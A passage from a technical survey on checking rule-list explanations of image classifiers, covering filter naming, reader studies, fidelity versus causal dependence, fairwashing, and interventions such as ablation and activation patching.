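Units are hard to name partly because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí explain that this happens because networks often store more features than they have units. One attempt to address this is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to separate such mixtures. Geng, Jiang and colleagues found a ResNet unit that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. The name "fox ears" would work in a rule about foxes but not in one about churches. They also found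 several units for the same concept, so deleting one "fox ears" predicate from a rule doesn't remove the concept from the network.

Some units may have no good name. Townsend and colleagues named each filter by looking at the ten images that activated it most, and settled for "TreesMisc" when they couldn't tell what a group of forest pictures had in common. Early units can also help predict an answer without matching anything a person would call a reason. In the transformer studied by Geng, Xing and colleagues, the leading rule for sadness in the first layer depended mostly on words such as "the" and "of" in certain positions, while the leading rule in the last layer depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression".

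Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming of filters, using photographs in which people had outlined every object. For each filter, the program takes the ten photographs that trigger the strongest response and calculates how much of the highlighted area each object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 names the filter "cabinets, door". The score favours large objects, because a wall or floor fills much of almost any highlighted area, even when the filter responds to something small in front of it.

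They checked the names by hand on test images and counted a name as correct if at least one of its objects was visible in the highlighted area. A wider margin puts more objects in each name, so it improves the result without making the names more informative. The check also covered only filters that were on, in images the rules classified correctly. But many rules contain conditions such as "not bed", which hold when a filter is off. Checking such conditions would require counting how many images contain a bed when the "bed" filter is off.

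## Checking that people can read and use the list

A program measures fidelity by applying the list exactly as written, but a person may forget an earlier rule or miss a blurred edge. It therefore helps to measure how often readers follow the list correctly separately from how often their answers match the model's.

### Counting rules, conditions and predicates

Many papers don't test readers and instead report the size of the list, usually as the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. For images, the number of distinct predicates also matters, because the reader has to learn to recognize each one in a photograph. Ten rules built from four predicates are easier to learn than ten built from twenty. The first version of VisionLogic, by Geng and colleagues, has roughly 567 predicates per class, which is too many for anyone to learn.

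*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) also measures how much rules overlap, how many cases match no rule and how many classes have at least one rule. The last measure can reveal a serious gap, as when a Bayesian rule list for data on patients with six diseases had no rule for two rare blood cancers.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting. This is a useful guideline, but it doesn't account for the order of the rules, which can make even a short list hard to read.

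### Conditions that the order hides

The third rule in the longer invented list, "else if the image was resized, manipulated", states one condition, but it applies only when no blurred edge surrounds a face, noise does not differ between regions, and the image was resized. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore count a rule's length in a list as its own conditions plus those of every rule above it. By that count, ten rules with one condition each have 55 conditions in total.

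Their published figures don't all follow this definition. For CBA, a program that produces ordered lists, they report 32 rules with an average length of 8.60. Even with one condition per rule, the cumulative average would be 16.5.

The cumulative count also exaggerates the difficulty of some lists. Forgetting an earlier rule causes a mistake only if that rule leads to a different answer. All three rules in the invented list lead to "manipulated", so somebody who reads the third one alone still gets the list's answer. If the list began with "if the whole photograph is out of focus, authentic", every later rule would need that exception. Counting only the earlier rules that lead to a different answer is more informative.

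*No silver bullet* examines whether a person can find, by hand, a smallest group of facts that guarantees the model's answer. In the invented list, "resized" is enough for a resized photograph. If the out-of-focus rule is at the top, the reason must be "resized and not out of focus".

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether readers notice such exceptions. They gave each of 47 students from a data-mining course either an unordered rule set or a Bayesian rule list, both learned from the patient data. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether two symptoms were enough to be certain of lung cancer, and described in their own words the patients with each of two diseases.

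| | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students with the list often left out the exceptions created by earlier rules. Some also treated the absence of one disease as a sign of another.

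This is good evidence that people misread lists, but weaker evidence that sets are better. Different programs built the set and the list, so the rules differed in content as well as order. The tasks also favoured sets, because describing a whole class from a list means collecting the class's rules and all their exceptions. The study did not test classifying a single patient, where the reader of a list can stop at the first match. If the two groups were about equal in size, the times and word counts for describing classes from the list come from fewer than ten correct answers.

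Rule sets also have hidden parts. Across the paper's three data sets, a default or a tie-break between conflicting rules decided 14% to 22% of cases.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied one kind of complexity at a time. They wrote rule sets about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the rules' answer, checked a suggested answer, or said whether changing one fact would make a difference. The study recruited 900 people online and kept 367 in the analysis. Most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who can already handle simple logic.

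| Change to the rule set | Added time per answer |
|---|---|
| one more rule | about 1 s |
| one more item in a rule's answer | about 2 s |
| one more new concept | about 6 s |
| one more repetition of a relevant condition | 1 to 2 s, not statistically significant |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. In the invented example, the list could define "suspicious face" as "blurred edge and uneven noise" and use that name in several rules. Surprisingly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time instead of using a name. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

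This conflicts with the common intuition that structured rules are easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives the example of checking whether an odd number of five statements is true. This takes 16 rules directly, but only eight with three intermediate concepts. The paper argues that the shorter version is much easier to follow, but acknowledges a lack of known psychological work to support this. Until somebody tests intermediate concepts on images, it seems safer to spell out combinations in a short list.

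None of the kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants probably slowed down where they might otherwise have made errors. They write that the number of rules had a significant effect on time only in the food version, but according to the p-values in their results, the effect was significant only in the medical version. The estimates are similar in both, so the mix-up hardly affects the conclusion.

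Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, found the same pattern for layout, with some design choices strongly affecting how efficiently people read the rules but barely changing their accuracy. A test that records only correct answers could therefore miss most of the benefit of a better layout.

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make simple predictions, and they made more mistakes. An auditor who wants to know whether a photograph would still be flagged without its blurred edge should test people on that kind of question directly.

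### Can readers predict the model?

The aliens' features were given in words, so readers only had to apply the rules. With photographs, readers also have to decide whether each predicate holds, and the list's prediction may differ from the model's even when they apply the list correctly.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well 26 students who had studied machine learning could predict a model's answers. Two tasks used tables of data about income and released prisoners. In each of the other two, the model answered questions about a single picture. The students saw examples of the model's answers, predicted new ones, and then predicted again after seeing explanations from LIME or Anchors. They could answer "I don't know".

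Each cell below gives the share of cases participants answered, the share of those answers that were correct, and the product of the two, which is roughly the share of all cases they predicted correctly.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One Anchors rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80%, 55%, 44% | 89%, 68%, 61% | 43%, 100%, 43% |
| Released prisoners | 64%, 83%, 53% | 55%, 98%, 54% | 25%, 98%, 24% |
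| First picture | 40%, 62%, 24% | 72%, 58%, 41% | 32%, 93%, 30% |
| Second picture | 31%, 68%, 21% | 54%, 76%, 41% | 27%, 99%, 27% |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize the middle figures, which are better for Anchors, and their students also answered faster with it. But the students predicted more cases correctly with LIME in all four tasks. They were also confidently wrong more often with LIME. For the first picture, this happened on about 30% of all questions, compared with 2% with Anchors. The more cautious answers with Anchors are better if a wrong prediction would do serious harm.

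A rule list with a default always gives an answer, so readers can't tell which lines are unreliable unless the list shows how often the model agrees with each one. The picture tasks provide little evidence about image predicates, because the Anchors rules named words in the question rather than parts of the picture.

*AtomEx* tests this more directly with a user study. People with a scorecard correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 60.4% of 24 new photographs (95% interval 56.1% to 64.7%), compared with about 50% for guessing. The scorecards averaged 98.4% fidelity in the main tests, although they did much worse when the rejected images came from similar classes. People probably lost much of that accuracy when they looked for the parts or added up the points. Because the study compares people's results with guessing, it doesn't separate the effect of the scorecard from that of the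 six solved examples.

A test of the invented list should include a group that sees the same solved examples without the rules. It should also use enough flagged photographs that a participant who always answers "authentic" scores badly. Participants need to be told that they are predicting the detector's answer, not the truth, as Geng and colleagues told theirs. Asking them to mark which predicates they see in each photograph would help separate mistakes in recognizing predicates from mistakes in applying the rules.

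### When a rule merely sounds right

People also judge rules by how plausible they sound. "If the image was resized, manipulated" sounds less plausible than "If a blurred edge surrounds a face, manipulated" because resizing doesn't match most people's idea of a fake. But adding the resizing rule to the invented list removes 40 of its 102 disagreements with the detector, so a reviewer who deleted the rule as implausible would make the list less faithful to the detector.

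*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty biases, heuristics and related effects that could distort how people read rules. Most of the evidence comes from general psychology, so the review is more useful for suggesting problems to test for than for estimating how common they are.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* tested several of these ideas by asking online participants to choose the more plausible of two rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents or cities. Across 1,002 judgments, participants preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities and showed no clear preference for films or traffic accidents.

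People may prefer longer rules partly because some of them read "and" as "or". When the researchers added test questions to exclude people who misunderstood "and", the preference disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. The share of people failing the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. In the invented data, 70 photographs have both a blurred edge and uneven noise, but 270 have at least one of them, so someone who misreads "and" would think the rule applies to almost four times as many images as it does. Wording the rule as "both of these are true" is safer than joining the conditions with "and".

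In the film task, some participants also saw each rule's support and consistency. They tended to prefer rules with higher consistency, but support had no measurable effect on their preferences. Such readers would choose a rule that is right for three out of three images over one that is right for 114 out of 120. A further test of the relevance of single conditions suggested that one relevant-sounding condition can make a whole rule persuasive.

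Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts instead of percentages, along with an interval for the consistency. The note on the first invented rule would then be "the detector flagged 114 of the 120 matching photographs". This wording may also stop readers from reversing the rule and concluding that 95% of flagged photographs have a blurred edge, when only 38% do.

Some of their other advice is harder to apply to a list. They suggest avoiding negations, which take more effort to process and are easily forgotten, but each rule after the first in a list carries an implied negation because it applies only when no earlier rule does. They also suggest putting the strongest rules first, because readers give more weight to what they see first, but reordering a list can change its predictions.

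### What a shorter list loses

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts a rule list that reproduces a small neural network exactly. The method needs the network's weights and works on tables of categorical data. Each hidden unit must output either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so for any given set of units above zero, the final score is a weighted sum of the input features. The method finds which inputs produce each set, and which of those inputs score high enough for a yes.

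Their example is a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not ripe. Two hidden units each output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The network classifies the tomato as ripe if the two outputs sum to at least 1. The exact list is therefore "if red and medium, ripe; else if red and big, ripe; else not ripe".

For real data, the exact lists can be enormous. Lal and Mithal also tested a shorter version that keeps only rules matching at least one training row:

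| Data | All rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of the short list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full list has 100% fidelity in every row. Removing 96% of the income rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point, while removing 10% of the car rules lowered it by 5.5 points. The number of rules removed therefore does not reliably predict how much fidelity falls.

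Lal and Mithal conclude that such lists can be safely shortened. Shortening is reasonable for the income data, but not for nursery admissions if the aim is to understand the network's mistakes. The short list agreed with the network on almost all test cases but on barely half of its errors. The sample of errors was small, and the car percentages look like fractions of only 13 mistakes, but a drop this large is still a reason for caution. Even the short lists are far too long to take in at once.

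In the peer review of *Beyond Local Explanations*, a reviewer suggested simplifying the method's formulas by logical minimization, which finds a shorter formula that is true of exactly the same cases. The researchers replied that this reduced formula size by about 80% but preserved only 34% of test coverage.

Ordinary logical minimization can't lose any matches, so the loss probably occurs because the method counts an image as covered only if one of its minimal sufficient sets appears in the formula. In Vasu and colleagues' published formula for "bedroom", for example, ordinary logic reduces the six combinations to "bed or wall", because every other combination contains one of those words. This cuts the number of statements from 11 to 2, or by 82%. But the bed alone or the wall alone was sufficient in only 30% of the bedroom images, compared with 70% for all six combinations.

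The researchers kept the long formulas because they wanted to expose spurious combinations, which minimization could hide. That makes sense for studying what suffices in single images. For a reader who checks only which objects are present, the long formula and its minimized version are equivalent, so the short one is better.

### Choosing a length

To see what brevity costs, extract lists of several lengths and plot their fidelity on fresh images against the number of rules. The plot should start with the default alone. For the invented detector, these are the points:

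| Rules | Conditions used | Fidelity | Agreement on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.700 | 0% |
| 1 | uneven noise | 0.856 | 63% |
| 2 | uneven noise, blurred edge | 0.898 | 78% |
| 3 | uneven noise, blurred edge, resized | 0.938 | 98% |

The one-rule list uses uneven noise, although the original list starts with the blurred edge. Deleting the original list's second rule would leave a fidelity of 0.808. Extracting a new list at each length is therefore better than cutting the end off a long one.

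The horizontal axis should show the number of rules. Lal and Mithal's plot uses percentages of the full list, so 20% is about 36 rules for the cars data and 2,560 for the income data. Where true labels are available, a second curve for the model's errors would show losses like the one in the nursery data.

A sensible choice is the shortest list whose fidelity is close enough to the best for the intended use. The third invented rule adds 4 percentage points of fidelity, with a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 5.7 if the rule was chosen using photographs other than those used to measure fidelity. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that one more rule takes a reader about a second, plus the time to look for signs of resizing. The rule is worth keeping unless a reader test shows that people can't recognize those signs.

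In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) optimize fidelity and readability together during extraction. This avoids comparing lists by hand, but somebody still has to decide how much fidelity to give up for a simpler explanation.

Asking people whether a list is clear doesn't show whether it describes the detector accurately. Everyone could follow a list that always answers "authentic", but it would match none of the detector's flags. Even a clear list with high fidelity may name the wrong features, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) used a study with domain experts to show that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model.

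## When a rule shows which feature the model uses

The first rule in the invented list, "if a blurred edge surrounds a face, manipulated", gives the detector's answer for 95% of the photographs it matches. A reader might take this as support for any of three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it means for this rule | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The detector flags most photographs of this kind that have a blurred edge around a face | The detector's answers for fresh photographs from the same source |
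| Dependence | Removing the blurred edge and nothing else would change the detector's answer | The detector's answers for altered photographs |
| Encoding | The detector represents the blurred edge internally, and that representation drives its answer | Access to the network, and experiments that change its internal values |

Fidelity, support and consistency all concern prediction, which is enough for someone who only wants to forecast the detector's answers on similar photographs. But a fact-checker who cites the blur as the reason for a flag assumes that the detector's answer depends on it, and so does a forger who sharpens the edge to escape detection. A developer who wants to repair the detector by changing one part of the network needs to know how the network encodes the blur.

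### Why agreement can't show dependence

The argument takes four steps:

1. Fidelity depends only on two answers for each test image, the list's and the model's.
2. Suppose two properties coincide in the test images, so that every image has both or neither. Replacing one with the other in a rule then changes none of the list's answers.
3. The two versions of the list therefore have exactly the same fidelity.
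4. The model may depend on one of the properties and ignore the other.

A rule list can have perfect fidelity and still contain a property that the model doesn't use. Support and consistency can't reveal this mistake either, because they are calculated from the same images and model outputs as fidelity.

*How do I fool you?* proves this with a small example. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. The model outputs yes when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs yes when $x_1 \ge 0$. Their outputs always match, although the explanation uses only $x_1$, which the model does not use.

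Two properties that almost always coincide are also hard to tell apart by fidelity. If they differ on 1% of the test images, exchanging them changes at most 1% of the list's answers, so fidelity moves by at most one percentage point. Several features together can also stand in for a missing one, as postcodes and other details can for race. A second theorem in the paper limits how much this can lower fidelity. Suppose a model uses race, and a substitute model without race disagrees with it on 3% of people. Suppose also that the best unrestricted explanation of the original model disagrees with it on 2% of people, and that leaving out race makes an explanation of the substitute worse by 1 percentage point. Then some explanation without race disagrees with the original model on at most 2% + 2 × 3% + 1% = 9% of people.

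*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the problem in statistical terms, treating an explanation as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions about a model. If those questions can't distinguish between incompatible explanations, the explanations will fit equally well. For example, when blur coincides with another property in a photograph, we can't tell which one the detector uses from its output for that photograph, but we can by asking what it would output without the blur.

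### Changing the photographs

Rule 1 and the invented detector agree on 114 photographs. Suppose an auditor makes two altered versions of each, one with the blurred edge removed and one prepared again from the source file without resizing.

| Change | Answers that switch to "authentic" | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred edge removed | 8 of 114 | 7% | 4% to 13% |
| Prepared again without resizing | 97 of 114 | 85% | 77% to 90% |

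The rule still predicts the detector's answers as well as before. But the detector seems to depend mostly on resizing for these photographs, perhaps because the program that pasted in the faces also resized them. The detector depends on the blurred edge in only 8 of the 114.

Both numbers need a control, because each alteration may change more than one thing. Preparing a photograph again also means saving it again, which can change the compression. The auditor should repeat the whole preparation with the resizing left in. If that also changes about 97 answers, resizing isn't the cause.

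The editing program used to remove the blur might leave traces that keep the detector's answer at "manipulated", so the 8 could be too low. To check this, the auditor can apply the same edit to photographs that the detector calls authentic and count how many it then flags as manipulated. Vasu and colleagues' blurred backgrounds had the same problem, since hiding part of an image can create a new cue.

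Another possibility is that either property alone is enough for a flag. Removing only one from a photograph that has both would then leave the flag in place, and an auditor who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the detector uses neither. Here 17 photographs were still flagged without resizing, so the next step is to remove the blur from those too. The auditor can also add a blurred edge to unresized photographs that the detector calls authentic, and check whether it then flags them.

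### Would more varied photographs do instead?

A natural reply to the argument from coinciding properties is that the test collection was too narrow. If it had included photographs that were blurred but not resized, or resized but not blurred, the wrong rule would have had lower fidelity.

This is often true. In the invented data, among photographs with neither a blurred edge nor uneven noise, the detector flags most of the resized ones and hardly any of the others, which hints that it uses resizing. But the collection has few photographs with a blurred edge and no resizing. Rule 1 matches 120 photographs, and if resizing explains the 97 changed answers, at most 23 of the 120 can be unresized. An auditor could look for more unresized photographs with a blurred edge and check whether the detector still flags them.

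But the auditor has to suspect resizing first. A vocabulary of 40 predicates has 780 pairs to separate, and the property the model uses may not be in the vocabulary. New photographs can also introduce new coincidences. If most of the blurred but unresized ones come from a single news agency, they may share a camera or a compression setting. And because fidelity is an average, ten photographs that separate the two properties can change it by at most one percentage point in a collection of 1,000. The auditor should therefore report agreement on those photographs separately.

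An ideal collection would contain pairs of photographs that differ only in the blurred edge. Comparing the detector's answers within such a pair is the same test as removing the blur. Enough variety would therefore reveal whether the detector depends on the blur, but only because the variety would amount to an intervention. A rule list that agreed with the model on every possible image would match it on every such pair, so its rules would correctly show which changes alter the model's answer, but nobody can test every possible image.

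Even if a rule list agreed with the model on every input, that would not show that the model encodes the distinctions in the rules, because two programs can compute the same answers in different ways. For example, Lal and Mithal's exact list for the tomato network has separate rules for medium and big red tomatoes, but neither of the network's hidden units distinguishes between the two sizes.

### Comparing what the list and the model rely on

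*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* uses "external fidelity" for agreement between the surrogate's answers and the model's, and "internal fidelity" for the degree to which the surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the model. The paper describes internal fidelity as notably hard to assess.

One way to measure it is to rank the features by importance in each model and compare the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

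$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the list ranks blur first, noise second and resizing third, and the detector's true order is the reverse, all three pairs disagree and $\tau = -1$. Identical rankings give $\tau = 1$.

This measure compares the importance of inputs and, despite its name, doesn't require looking inside the model. At best, it provides evidence that the model depends on a feature, not that the model encodes it. Even that evidence is only as good as the importance scores. The paper notes that these can be misleading when features are correlated, which is when the measure is most needed. Rankings can also match when the logic differs. For example, "blur and noise" and "blur or noise" may give both properties equal importance, but the two rules differ on a photograph with only one of the properties.

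### Lists built to hide unfairness

Since many lists can have similar fidelity, somebody with a reason to mislead can choose among them. *Fairwashing* defines its title as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value, and shows how to do it with rule lists. Its program, LaundryML, adds a penalty for unfairness to the CORELS score:

$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

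Unfairness here is the difference between two groups of people in how often the list outputs yes. A larger $\beta$ produces lists that look fairer. The program finds 50 lists for each setting, and a dishonest company could present whichever list suits it.

The tests used two tables about people, with a random forest as the model for each. From the lists with at most half the model's unfairness, the researchers picked the one with the highest fidelity:

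| Prediction | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, comparing men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Reoffending, comparing racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important attribute for the income model but the least important for its rule list. The income list is therefore convincing but misleading about the model's use of gender. The reoffending list's predictions differ from its model's for one person in four, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

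These lists hide unfairness partly because their answers sometimes differ from the model's. With two groups of equal size, changing the answers for 9.2% of people can narrow the gap between the groups by up to 18 percentage points. The income list had to narrow it by only 7 points. An auditor who can query the model should measure the gap in the model's own answers instead of trusting the list, and should compare how the list differs from the model in each group.

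Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that testing the list on new people usually doesn't expose the trick. Their misleading explanations had similar fidelity for people outside the group they were built for, and for models other than the original target. On four tabular datasets, logistic regressions with less than half the model's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 81% to 96% of people, depending on the dataset. They also tested rule lists, but these percentages are only for logistic regression.

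They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity. A wide range means that explanations can be manipulated substantially while keeping high fidelity. The same idea applies to features. If only some of the near-optimal lists contain the blurred edge, fidelity gives little reason to believe that the detector depends on it. If they all contain it, the evidence is stronger, though the real cause could still be something missing from the vocabulary.

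### Trusting a model because of the words

*How do I fool you?* also tested whether misleading explanations change people's minds. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most often wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. Because the model was a readable set of rules, they could show some participants the model itself and find out what they thought of it.

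Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| Shown to the student | Fidelity | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four | 98.9% | yes | yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | no | no | 70% |
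| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | no | yes | 88% |

Each version had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is too large to be a fluke. The three explanations had nearly equal fidelity, so the features in them must have caused the contrast. The students' reasons support this. All the students had read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but it evidently didn't help much.

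Six other students could explore different explanations of the model interactively, including ones organized by race or gender, and only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive exploration solves the problem.

The researchers designed these explanations to mislead, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary extraction has this effect. But a program that isn't designed to mislead can produce the same kind of list. "Blurred edge around a face" sounds like something a forensic expert would look for, so people may well trust a detector with that rule more than one with a rule about resizing.

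### Cues that nobody suspects

A list can also miss a cue because nobody knows to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of image classifiers reveal such cues. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and trained networks on the results.

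To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the cue that the network assigned to a class other than the cue's, added the cue, and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as relying on the cue if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, tests of how sensitive the network is to a concept chosen in advance, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. The heatmaps could reveal the tag when the researchers looked at tagged images, but they often highlighted it even for networks that did not use it. The concept test could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if someone tested for them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

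In a study with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network. For networks that relied on a cue, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when people don't know about the cue. That is slightly harsh, because every kind of explanation lowered the rating by a point. Still, a rating of 3 means the person is undecided, and these networks should have been rejected. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some of them may help.

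None of the three methods is a rule list, but rule lists share the concept test's weakness because they can contain only the words that somebody supplied. For an auditor, the study's most useful tool is the test the researchers used to check their own networks, which adds a suspected cue and counts how many answers change. This test needs only query access and directly measures whether the model depends on the cue.

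### Switching off parts of the network

Claims about what a network encodes require experiments on its internal values. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers set one or more hidden units to zero or an average value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the answer changes.

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, used ablation to check extracted rules. Their method, CoReX, finds the filters in a network's last convolutional layer that contribute most to its answers, locates the areas they respond to, and learns rules about how those areas are arranged. One example is "it is a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle". The researchers first switched off the filters that seemed irrelevant. They then also switched off every filter that appears in the rules, and compared the network's f-scores on the true labels:

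| Images | Fidelity of the rules | Filters in the rules | f-score with those filters on | f-score with them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces, training | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal and scrambled faces, test | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, test | 99.8% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumours and healthy tissue, test | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

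Fidelity is almost the same in every row, but the effect of switching off the filters ranges from drastic to none. The rules for teapots matched the network on 99.7% of images, yet the network still classified every image correctly with all the filters in those rules switched off. The results for faces support the expected drop in performance, but those for teapots and tissue don't, although Finzel and colleagues say that their results highly support it.

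The teapot result doesn't prove that the network normally ignores those filters, because other filters may carry the same information and take over when those are switched off. Large drops are ambiguous too, since switching off 44 filters could damage a network whatever they represent. A fairer comparison would switch off the same number of equally active filters that the rules don't mention. The random boxes in the VisionLogic study showed how much such a comparison can change the interpretation.

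### Erasing a concept

A concept may be spread over many units, so Canizales and colleagues remove a direction from the network's internal features. They translate an image's features into CLIP's space, where each concept has a vector, and change them so that the chosen concept's score is zero. They then translate the result back and run the rest of the network on it.

This produces two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when the method erases every other concept in the vocabulary. In one example, "harbour" alone was enough for a network to recognize some photographs of ships. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. These explanations resemble the sufficient and necessary sets of image parts, but the method edits the network's features instead of the picture, so it doesn't need a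 realistic version of the photograph with the harbour removed.

Checking every combination of erased concepts would take too long, so Canizales and colleagues assume that if the model keeps its original answer when some concepts are erased, restoring any of them won't change that answer. They report evidence for this on their networks, but a similar assumption can fail for pixels, as it did when the classification of the ladybug image changed to newt.

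Erasure can also remove more than its target. Suppose the vectors for "ship" and "water" each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the water component from a pure "ship" vector lowers its ship score from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Canizales and colleagues propose a method that sets the target's score to zero and leaves the scores of all other concepts in the vocabulary unchanged. This is a clear improvement, but it can't protect concepts missing from the vocabulary.

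They compared it with two existing erasure methods. One of these, SpLiCE, rebuilds the features from a few concepts before erasing anything. For the VGG19 networks, the rebuilding alone often changed the answer, so they dropped SpLiCE for those networks. Every study of this kind should include a simple control run in which nothing is erased.

The results on which concepts matter are mixed. Ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the images in a group that the network treated alike, such as deer that it classified correctly. But when CLIP classified satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each a complete explanation, and both were among the five explanations that applied to the most images. The direction that CLIP's text encoder gives to the word "fairy" probably overlaps with something useful in those images. Intervening on a direction can therefore change the model's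 output even when the word attached to it is the wrong name for the feature.

### Swapping values between images

Activation patching, another common test, copies internal values from one image's run to another's. It works best with two versions of the same photograph. For the invented detector, one version could include resizing and the other not:

1. Run the detector on both versions and record the value of hidden unit 41 each time.
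2. Run it on the unresized version again, but replace the unit's value with the one from the resized version.
3. See whether the answer changes from "authentic" to "manipulated".
4. Do the reverse, putting the unresized value into the run on the resized version.

If the answer changes in step 3, the unit's value is enough to produce a flag in that photograph. If the flag disappears in step 4, the value from the resized version was necessary for it. The reverse swap is more informative than setting the unit to zero, because the unit may never be zero on real photographs.

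Good evidence that the unit encodes resizing must also show that it tracks resizing across many photographs, including those without a blurred edge. Otherwise the swap might work because the unit responds to compression or some other change that came with the resizing. Swapping in values from unrelated photographs, or swapping other units, shows how often the answer would change anyway.

Several units may carry the same information, so swapping just one may not change the answer. Swapping a whole layer often will, but this only shows that the information passed through that layer. Mixing values from two runs may also put the network in a state that no real image produces, and its answer there may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. These tests require full access to the network, so an outsider who can only query it can establish that its answers depend on a feature, but not that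 it encodes that feature.

### Is it worth explaining a black box at all?

These problems could be a reason to avoid black boxes. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reports that Rudin, who helped develop CORELS and Bayesian rule lists, argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong". Rudin's reasoning is that a list that always matched the model could replace it, so a list that only explains the model must sometimes give a different answer. Someone whose bail depends on the model has good reason to object if the answers differ in the cases that matter.

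The evidence on fairwashing and misplaced trust supports Rudin's concern that explanations of black boxes can mislead. Her argument for using a readable model instead is strongest for tabular data, where such a model may be about as accurate as the black box. It is harder to apply to photographs, because a model that comes with its own explanation can mislead in the same way.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) shows this with vision transformers that explain a classification by assigning evidence to parts of the image, such as a bird's wing. Transformers mix information between regions, so the evidence assigned to the wing may come from other parts of the image. When the researchers replaced a part with a plain colour, a blur or noise, five such models still assigned it 62% to 108% of the original evidence. Accuracy on bird photographs fell by at least 33 percentage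 points when each model had to process the parts separately.

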